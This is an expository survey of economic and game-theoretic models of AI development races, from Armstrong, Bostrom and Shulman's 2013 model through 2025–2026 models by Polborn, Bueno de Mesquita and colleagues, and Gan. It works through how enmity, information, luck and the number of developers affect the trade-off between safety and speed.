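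The search for planets around other stars illustrates the choice. When Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, several teams had been looking for them without success since the 1970s. Klein and colleagues point out that these failures made the search less promising but also discouraged competitors. Queloz and his supervisor, Michel Mayor, found the first such planet in 1995.

A single agency funding all the research would invest the same total amount as the competing investors, but it would time the spending differently. It could hold some of the money back until pending results arrived, and so avoid paying for work that an earlier success would make redundant. An investor with only one chance to invest can't wait. When Klein and colleagues let investors choose when to invest, long delays still lead to bursts of investment separated by pauses.

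The paper cites data on US companies from 1968 to 2020 in which research spending alternates between periods of inactivity and sharp increases. Its model offers one possible explanation, though changes in a company's finances could produce a similar pattern.

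## The first models of AI races (2013–2024)

In the economic models, a firm that loses a race loses at most its investment and its existing business. A race to build a powerful AI could end badly for everyone, including the winner, if the developers neglect safety to be first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented one of the earliest models of this danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University (journal version 2016). They found that a race becomes more dangerous when the teams are more hostile to one another, and usually when there are more teams. To their surprise, they also found that it becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about one another's abilities. Later models support the finding about hostility but revise the other two.

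### Safety as the price of speed

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $x$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Each team then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $x-s$, and the highest score wins. Reducing safety by 0.1 therefore helps a team as much as increasing its capability by 0.1.

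The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, since only the winner deploys an AI. The prize for success is 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losing payoff is $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when $e=0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e=1$.

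This race has no arrival rates or research budgets. A team can improve its chances only by taking fewer precautions, and the only luck is in the draw of capabilities. The parameter $\mu$ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If $\mu$ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If $\mu$ is much larger, cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

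### When everyone knows who leads

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below $s-\Delta$. Winning in this way is worth almost $s-\Delta$ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. It therefore stays behind if

$$(1-e)s\ge s-\Delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

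The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5 and the runner-up chooses 0.3, so the runner-up would win if the leader were any more careful. Two equal teams with any enmity between them take no precautions.

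The average risk depends on the average lead. On average, $n$ random draws divide the range from 0 to $\mu$ into $n+1$ equal stretches, and the lead is one of them, so its mean is $\mu/(n+1)$. If $e$ is 1 and $\mu$ is at most 1, the leader's safety simply equals its lead, and the expected risk of disaster is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{n+1}.$$

With $\mu=1$, the risk is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader.

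For other levels of enmity, the risk is $1-\mu/(e(n+1))$ when $\mu \le e$. When $\mu > e$, the risk is that amount plus $(\mu-e)^{n+1}/(e(n+1)\mu^n)$, because a leader that is already completely safe can't use a larger lead to become safer.

### When teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This may seem odd, but they argue that AI researchers were in much the same position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon es/\mu$. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, $\varepsilon/n$.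 The two balance when

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

again with a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the more capable teams take more precautions. A team with capability $x$ chooses

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{e(n-1)+1},$$

up to a maximum of 1, and the most capable team wins. With $K$ for the denominator, the expected risk is $1-n\mu/((n+1)K)$ if $\mu$ is at most $K$, and $K^n/((n+1)\mu^n)$ if it is larger. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases.

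| Enmity | $\mu$ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand in the race. A team that can't tell whether it is far ahead, far behind or almost level has little reason to cut safety, because a slightly higher score probably won't change the result.

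Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. Armstrong and colleagues write that private information is safer when enmity is 1, but by their formulas the two are equally dangerous unless $\mu$ is greater than 1. When enmity is below 1 and $\mu$ is no greater than $e$, public information is safer. Private information is much safer when capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as $\mu$ grows. With public information, the leader cuts safety whenever one rival is close behind, which happens much more often.

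Adding teams usually raises the risk, but this too has exceptions. With public information, more teams always raise the risk, and with no information they raise it unless the race remains completely safe. But with private information and a large $\mu$, five teams can be slightly safer than two, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. Armstrong and colleagues say that more teams certainly make the race more dangerous when capability matters little, but their formula supports this only if the teams are hostile enough. When enmity is below 1/7, a third team reduces the risk.

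They suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They are more cautious about secrecy, because secrecy can also prevent the trust an agreement would need.

### An edge too small to matter

In this model, the leading racer always wins, however small its lead. The blog post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* identifies this rule as the cause of the race to the bottom. If two racers have the same score, one of them can turn an even chance of winning into a certainty by giving up a billionth of its safety. The extra risk is negligible, so it cuts safety. Its rival then has the same reason to cut a little more, and so on.

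Enmity hardly matters to this argument, because almost any gain is worth a negligible risk. With private information and $\mu=0.5$, two teams face a 67% risk of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, even if their enmity is only 0.01.

The post replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a chance of winning that changes gradually. Let $P$ be a racer's chance of winning, $s$ its safety and $s_2$ its rival's safety. The racer expects $Ps+(1-P)(1-e)s_2$, and a small shift of effort from safety to speed is worthwhile only if

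$$\frac{\text{percentage fall in }s}{\text{percentage rise in }P}<1-\frac{(1-e)s_2}{s}.$$

Suppose both racers have a safety of 0.8 and equal chances of winning, and enmity is 0.5. The right side is then 0.5. If a racer could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of 10%, it should accept a relative fall in safety of at most about 5%, to 0.76. A racer whose rival is more than twice as safe should shift effort back to safety, because it would prefer the rival to win.

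A reckless rival, however, can give even a racer without enmity a reason to cut safety. In an example from the post, a racer could match its rival's speed, and so have an even chance of winning, by becoming just as unsafe. Its chance of winning and its safety both change in proportion to the effort it shifts from safety to speed. A reader of the post showed in a correction that the racer should cut safety if its chance of winning is below 1/4, and stop when that chance reaches 1/4. This holds however unsafe the rival is, as long as the rival is less safe than the racer was at first.

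The same objection weakens the finding about information. One reader argued that ignorance makes the race safer in the original model only because it makes the winner less certain. If chance already makes the winner uncertain, and companies that come second still earn a lot, then knowing more about one another may do the teams little harm.

In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up in an equilibrium with very low safety because all of them have better alternatives. They could draw lots to decide who drops out, for example, or enforce an agreement on part of the work, such as publishing safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two equal teams with an enmity of 1 are certain to cause a disaster, which is worth 0 to both. But if they tossed a coin and the loser dropped out, the winner could develop its AI in complete safety, and each team's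 expected payoff would be 0.5.

Low safety is still an equilibrium, because the loser of the toss would gain by secretly re-entering the race with slightly less safety than its rival. Ord's argument therefore depends on whether companies can enforce such an agreement, which is also the problem in later models of stopping a race.

Sharing the prize would reduce the reason to break an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose two teams have public information, $\mu=1$ and an enmity of 1. If each promises half its winnings, and regards the donation as half as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 2/3. The risk of disaster falls from 67% to 52%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.24, even after the donation. Bova and colleagues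 find that teams have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. The promise takes effect only if every team joins, and the teams have to trust the winner to keep it.

### Which teams enter

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would enter a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could solve any kind of problem as well as a human. They use an all-pay contest, in which everyone who competes has to pay but only one can win. If a team invests $x$ and all teams together invest $X$, its chance of winning is

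$$\frac{a\,x}{b+X},$$

where $a$ is the best chance it could ever have and $b$ reflects how difficult the problem is for it. The prize is 1, and each unit of investment costs $c$.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team maximizes its chance of winning, provided it doesn't expect to lose money. A team expects no loss as long as the teams' total investment is at most $a/c-b$, which they call its competition coefficient. The team with the highest coefficient keeps investing until the total reaches that coefficient. Teams with lower coefficients would lose money at that level, so they stay out. Two or more teams can compete only if they tie for the highest coefficient.

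Suppose the stronger of two teams has $a=0.8$ and the weaker one has $a=0.6$, and both have $b=1$ and $c=0.2$. Their coefficients are 3 and 2. The stronger team invests 3, has a 60% chance of building an AGI and just breaks even. The weaker team invests nothing.

If the stronger team instead wants profit, it invests less, and the weaker team can compete. In the equilibrium, the stronger team invests 0.75 and the weaker one 1.25, so their chances of winning are 20% and 25%. The chance that either builds an AGI falls from 60% to 45%. Naudé and Dimitri's prediction that few teams will compete therefore depends on the leader caring more about winning than about money. They also point out that Amazon, IBM and Google held most US patent applications in machine learning, though this count left out Chinese companies.

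Naudé and Dimitri think having few teams is good for safety, but they take this view from Armstrong and colleagues. Naudé and Dimitri's own model doesn't include safety, as Bova and colleagues note, so it can't show whether a single team that spends everything it can afford would be more careful than two that spend less.

Their policy proposals have mixed effects for a similar reason. A second prize for useful but less powerful AI would lead the strongest team to invest more, which they expect to improve the quality of its work. But it would also make an AGI more likely, and they accept that public control would then be more urgent. A tax on the winner would have the opposite effect by making the race less profitable. They suggest taxing a more dangerous AGI at a higher rate, which would require the government to measure the danger.

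### How far away the breakthrough is

The models described so far have only a final prize, but AI companies also earn money from products along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes both in a race of many rounds. Developers share a market in every round, and the first to finish the last round wins a much larger prize. A developer that cuts safety saves the cost of precautions and works $g$ times as fast, but with probability $q$ it causes a disaster and loses all its earnings. In the main version, the disaster hurts only the developer that causes it.

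Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to simulate 100 developers that race in pairs. Developers that earn less tend to copy those that earn more, rather than calculate the best response to their rivals. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

If the breakthrough is only a few rounds away, the final prize matters most. Suppose the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe race would last, cutting safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If we ignore the smaller income from products, two safe developers each earn 50 a round on average. If only one cuts safety, it earns 60 and its rival nothing. If both do, each earns 30, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

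More generally, developers are better off if all of them are safe when $q$ is greater than $1-1/g$, but safe behaviour spreads through the population only when $q$ is greater than $1-1/(3g)$. If cutting safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are $1/3$ and $7/9$. When $q$ is below $1/3$, neither condition holds, and when it is above $7/9$, both do. When $q$ is between the two, developers would be better off if all of them were safe, but safe behaviour does not spread.

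| Risk of disaster from cutting safety | What earns developers more | What spreads | Effect of requiring precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting safety | Cutting safety | Lowers earnings |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Cutting safety | Raises earnings |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions | Little or none |

If the breakthrough is very far away, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and developers may take precautions even when they would all earn more without them. In an example with the numbers that Han and colleagues use, the market is worth 4 a round and precautions cost each developer 1. An unsafe developer has a 20% risk of disaster and a 50% chance in each round of being caught and earning nothing from that round. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones average 1.2 each. Yet a developer does better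 to be safe whatever its rival does, because it gets the whole market whenever the rival is caught.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage developers to take risks in such a case. They measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, and their conclusion holds only for that measure. A disaster that also hurt users or the public could easily outweigh a gain of 0.2 per round. Still, the model shows why the same rule can help in one race and be unnecessary in another, and why a regulator would need to know both the risk and how far away the breakthrough is.

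Regulation is needed more often when there are more developers. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts safety, and in a short race that developer wins. Developers therefore cut safety against their common interest over a wider range of risks, and the range in which they would act safely without regulation disappears. This supports Armstrong and colleagues' view that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous, although the two models have little else in common.

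### Capable laggards

According to Armstrong and colleagues, a race with public information is most dangerous when the teams are almost level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a race can also become safer when the laggard catches up. In their model, two states are each at one of three levels of knowledge and have the same chance of reaching the next level in every period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, there is no risk.

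A state at the lowest level has no weaker version to fall back on, so it must take the full risk or wait. If it catches up with the leader, it can deploy something as powerful as before with much less risk. A state in this model keeps what it has learned about safety, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a more capable team can use its advantage for safety but has to give up that safety when a rival comes close.

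The laggard's choice depends on enmity and on its chance of success. Suppose it will lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Compared with losing, winning would leave it $e$ better off, where $e$ is its enmity, and a disaster would leave it $1-e$ worse off. Deploying is therefore worthwhile if $0.3e$ exceeds $0.1(1-e)$, which happens when enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 2%, enmity would have to exceed 0.83.

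Stafford and colleagues find that the most dangerous laggard is a hostile one that can still win. A weak or less hostile laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise reports that participants who were behind tended to take more risks.

Their second finding is that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because a state may then deploy a version it would otherwise have considered too risky. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If deploying the most powerful version has a 21% risk of disaster, both states wait, and if they draw level they deploy the weaker version, which has a 5% risk. If engineers reduce the 21% risk to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately. Under the model's rules, the chance that the race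 ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%.

Further improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already taking the greatest risk they can. If the states are so hostile that they would deploy the riskier version anyway, improvements reduce the danger from the start. The example also assumes that the states settle on the safest equilibrium, so it may underestimate the danger in both cases.

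### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, go back to Armstrong and colleagues' model and remove the assumption that the highest score always wins. If two states have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}.$$

The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. When $m$ is 0, a coin toss decides the winner, and as $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

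Two states that know they are equally capable show how much difference luck makes. In the original model they take no precautions. With luck, a state that gives up a little safety gains only a slightly better chance of winning, so it stops cutting safety at

$$s=\frac{2}{me},$$

or takes full precautions if this is more than 1. The table shows the result for an enmity of 1.

| Decisiveness $m$ | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety of two equal states |
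|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 |
| No luck | 100% | 0 |

This confirms the objection in the blog post. A race to the bottom requires that a small lead makes a large difference, but not that an infinitesimal lead always wins, because safety is already very low when $m$ is 20. Luck also restores the effect of enmity when information is private, and safety then becomes complete as enmity approaches zero.

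Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety if they discover they are close. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and $\mu=1.44$, public information is safer than private information until $m$ reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, as in the original model.

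Even without any luck, public information isn't always the more dangerous of the two. For the values in this example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49% in both cases, and public information is safer when enmity or $\mu$ is lower. The original warning about information therefore applies only to some highly decisive races.

In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories had published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the original model's prediction. They think uncertainty about how to make progress could explain this. They also warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

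Their historical examples are suggestive at best. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had four. This shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but the missile counts don't measure how careful either side was.

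The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. But the country had also entered the war by then, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

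Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since a laggard might cause an accident while testing its technology. The more the overall risk depends on the loser, the less each state benefits from its own precautions, and the fewer it takes. With an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, states take half as many precautions when the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally as when only the winner's matter. This doesn't hold if the race is so safe that states would take full precautions anyway.

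How the number of competitors affects the risk depends on who can cause a disaster and how. In a later model from Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the least careful player determines the risk for everyone, and two competitors can be more dangerous than three or more. The effect of enmity is more consistent, since more enmity never makes the race safer in the models of Stafford and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

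## How the number of AI developers changes speed and risk (2025–2026)

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more teams usually make an AI race more dangerous. Three newer models give different results. Polborn finds that the race is most dangerous with two developers and becomes safer as more join. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that more firms increase both speed and risk. The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that labs race harder when there are more of them, but only under one assumption about how much danger each lab adds. The answer matters to governments, which can allow or block mergers, limit computing power and start their own projects.

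### The least careful player

Polborn begins with the fear among physicists building the first atomic bomb that its heat might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, was prepared to go ahead if the chance of this was below about three in a million. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model of the explosion.

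In Polborn's model, each of $N$ players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions, a higher $x$, make the technology more powerful. But if any player exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance, there is a shared disaster. The risk therefore depends only on the highest $x$. If there is no disaster, player $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{x_i^\alpha}{\sum_j x_j^\alpha},$$

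where $\alpha$ measures how decisive an advantage is. A player gets $V$ for winning, 0 for losing and −1 in a disaster.

A player that is stricter than the loosest player doesn't reduce the risk, so it can relax to match the loosest and improve its odds of winning without adding risk. All players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions. Any further loosening does raise the risk, and the player with the largest prize has the strongest reason to accept that. That player's preferences alone determine how much restraint the group can maintain.

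For restraint to last, this player must not gain by loosening its restrictions by 1%. That requires

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\alpha V\le\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{V}{N}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the loosening reduces everyone's chance of avoiding a disaster. On the left is the extra chance of winning times the prize. On the right is the extra risk times what the player would lose, which is its survival plus its expected winnings.

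With more players, a small advantage is less likely to beat all the others, so the left side falls. The right side falls much less if the prize is small, because a disaster is just as bad for a player however many others it harms. A lone developer has nobody to beat, so it takes no risk.

The table shows the risk if risk rises in proportion to $x$ and the prize is a tenth of the loss from a disaster.

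| How decisive an advantage is | Chance of beating one rival with 10% looser restrictions | Risk with 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=3$ | 57% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| $\alpha=30$ | 95% | 42% | 40% | 38% | 34% |

These figures allow for both large and small changes in a player's restrictions. Polborn's formula covers only small changes and gives lower risks for large groups, such as 21% instead of 34% in the bottom right corner. With three or more players, a large change can benefit a player even when a small one doesn't, because the chance of winning rises more and more steeply until it reaches one half. Risk is still highest with two players, but adding players reduces it by less than the formula predicts.

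The result also depends on who joins. Polborn keeps the largest prize the same as the group grows, but a newcomer may value winning more than anyone already in the race. Suppose two players each have a prize of 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 3. If a third player joins with the same prize, the risk falls from 6.7% to 6.1%. If the newcomer's prize is 0.3 instead, the risk rises to 15%.

These equilibria are also the least dangerous. It is always an equilibrium, too, for every player to drop all restrictions, because a player that tightened its own would fall behind without making anyone safer. Polborn expects players to settle on the best equilibrium, as they would if they chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Developers that work in secret have less reason to be confident of reaching it.

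### Racing toward a loss

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

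Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI becomes so dangerous that reaching it has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

A simple example, which isn't from their paper, shows how this works. Suppose the winner gains 10 if AGI goes well, every firm loses 20 if it goes badly, and both outcomes are equally likely. The firm that reaches AGI first then expects −5. A firm that leaves the race to its rival expects −10, since it can't win but still bears the risk. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects −7.5. Both firms therefore race, although both would prefer that nobody did. The defensive races of the 1980s had a similar logic, except that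 a firm feared only that its rival would win.

A worse catastrophe doesn't change the decision in this example. If the loss were 200 instead of 20, joining would still beat staying out by 2.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same in a model of when to deploy AGI, because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out.

However, this cancellation holds only if the firm doesn't add to the danger by joining. If its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 60%, the firm in the example would be indifferent between joining and staying out when a catastrophe meant a loss of 20. With a loss of 200, it would stay out, because joining would be worth −118 and staying out −100. So a firm that believes its own work makes a catastrophe more likely has a selfish reason to hold back, and that reason grows with the size of the catastrophe.

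Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that the model offers a new way to understand AI companies that ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. They need not be acting in the public interest, since a rule that binds every company also frees each one from the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

### What a lab demands for a month's delay

Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI labs. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline, three labs each use 50% of their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety research. The takeoff takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe along the way.

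Delay gives safety research time to accumulate, and a year of research at the baseline rate cuts the danger from every later model by almost two thirds. But a slower lab also spends more months with models that are already dangerous. The value of a month is the net reduction in cumulative hazard when all the labs delay by one more month. Without any learning about safety, this value would be negative, and no lab would have a reason to slow down.

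A lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is above its hurdle. Arriving a month earlier is worth the monthly discount rate, $r$, to the lab. It also multiplies the lab's odds against each rival by $e^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly earlier arrival raises the odds of winning. When the labs are level, these better odds are worth $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. The prize share $\pi$ is

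$$\pi=\frac{V}{V+NB},$$

where $B$ is what each lab keeps after the takeoff even if it doesn't win the prize.

When one of $N$ labs slows down alone, the industry's hazard falls by only $1/N$ as much as when all of them do, but that lab bears the whole cost of its delay. The value of a month must therefore be $N$ times the lab's cost, which makes its hurdle

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Gan sets $r$ at 0.0025, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at 0.5, so a lab one year ahead has 2.5 times a rival's odds. With three labs, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the fact that each lab causes only a third of the hazard, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

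Under a common rule, all labs use the research share that maximizes their joint payoff. They then reach the breakthrough together, so no lab can improve its odds by hurrying, and the hurdle is just $r$, or 0.25% a month. The table shows the results.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
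| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule limits research to a tiny share of the labs' compute, which looks almost like a ban. But that compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months the labs have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, and even a tiny share allows a lot of research. The largest reduction in risk therefore depends on hardware growing at this pace for almost six years while the labs use hardly any of it for research. If they can delay by only a year, the risk is still 47%.

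### How much danger each developer adds

Like the firms in Lee and Wilde's model, the labs in Gan's model work harder when they have more rivals. If the prize share stayed at 0.5, the hurdle would be 4.3% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 16.3% with five. In Gan's own comparison, the prize and each lab's stake stay fixed, so the prize share shrinks as labs join, and the hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

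This appears to contradict Polborn, but both models have the same formula for how much a level racer gains from a slight advantage. Let $v$ be the prize divided by what a losing racer would lose in a disaster. As a fraction of everything the racer has at stake, its gain is proportional to

$$\frac{(N-1)\,v}{N(N+v)}.$$

The models differ in how much extra risk the racer weighs against this gain. In Polborn's model, a player that relaxes its restrictions raises the risk by the full amount, whereas in Gan's baseline, a lab that speeds up raises it by only $1/N$ of the increase that would occur if all the labs sped up. To account for this, we multiply the formula by $N$ and get $(N-1)v/(N+v)$, which always rises with the number of racers.

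The table shows the gain divided by the extra risk, with the value for two racers set to 100.

| Prize compared with loser's loss in a disaster | Extra risk from one racer's haste | 2 racers | 3 racers | 5 racers | 10 racers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | The full amount | 100 | 90 | 66 | 37 |
| Three times | The full amount | 100 | 111 | 100 | 69 |
| One tenth | One $N$th | 100 | 135 | 165 | 187 |
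| Three times | One $N$th | 100 | 167 | 250 | 346 |

Polborn's claim that two is the most dangerous number holds only if the prize is no larger than the loss. A player whose prize equals the loss would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and causing a disaster, and Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse such a bet. That is plausible for a person facing death, but a company that considers only its own business may accept it. In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times what a losing lab would lose. With that prize, three players would be more dangerous than two even in Polborn's model.

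Gan's baseline assumes that the industry's hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. A lab in an industry of five is therefore two fifths as dangerous as an identical lab in an industry of two. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, not to estimate physical risk. In an alternative version, a lab is equally dangerous however many others there are. The hurdle then hardly changes with the number of labs, rising from 7.5% with two to a peak of 8.3% with three and falling back to 7.5% with five.

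In this version, the total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, because every lab is another possible source of catastrophe. If two labs each had an independent 6.7% chance of causing a disaster, their combined risk would be 13%. With five labs at 4.7% each, it would be 21%. So the industry may become more dangerous even if extra developers make each one more careful. In Polborn's model, by contrast, an equally careful newcomer adds no danger, because all the technologies fail at the same threshold.

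Much therefore depends on whether different companies' systems would fail for the same reasons. But similar technology can also increase risk. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study when firms deploy risky AI and find that competition is more likely to cause a race to the bottom when the firms' technologies are more alike.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms share a fixed pool of resources, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute. The first model suits a government deciding whether to break up a large developer, while Gan's is closer to a new company arriving with new money.

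### Where the numbers come from

Gan's figures describe a scenario and don't estimate the actual danger. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then sets $\kappa$, the strength of the contest, so that racing labs spend half their compute on research. Because Gan chose this value to produce the assumed race, the model can't be used to confirm that the contest is this strong.

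The calibration shows that discounting and the shared hazard can't explain the assumed speed by themselves. Together they give a hurdle of only 0.75% a month, while the value of a month is 8.3% when labs spend half their compute on research.

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on which of the two causes one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the level under the common rule. If each lab instead starts by counting in full the hazard its research adds, but still competes for the prize, its research share falls to 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

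The order matters because the causes reinforce each other. With three labs, the shared hazard triples the effect of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Either cause alone would lead to little research, so a policy that removed just one of them would slow the labs greatly.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is lower, at 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is 44%, so the shared hazard matters more than the prize in this case. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of $\kappa$ produces the assumed race, because labs would spend more than half their compute on research even if speed didn't affect who won.

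That is a serious limitation, since surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan replies that the model assumes a takeoff at full speed, so its figure should be higher than an estimate that covers all possible futures. The model also cannot reproduce the assumed race if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Labs then gain more by getting through the dangerous period quickly. If $\kappa$ stays at its baseline value and the takeoff lasts nine months, they spend 95% of their compute on research.

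The common rule changes slower takeoffs less. With a takeoff of 36 months at full speed and $\kappa$ refitted, the rule lengthens the takeoff to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%. Gan also varies the other inputs one at a time and finds that 69% to 96% of the gap closes when the contest is removed first. This range holds only if the model's general structure is right. For instance, the labs choose one research share for the entire takeoff and can't react to one another along the way, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can.

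### Mergers

In Gan's baseline, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Going from five to four doesn't change it, because the labs already spend all their compute on research except for the fixed 5% for safety. Reducing the number of developers would therefore help only once few were left.

A merger also differs from Gan's comparison, which amounts to closing a lab, because the merged company would own the compute of both labs. By Gan's formula, a lab with twice the compute would complete the takeoff in about 14 months instead of 18 at the same research share. A merger would therefore delay the takeoff only if weaker competition slowed the company by more than the extra compute sped it up.

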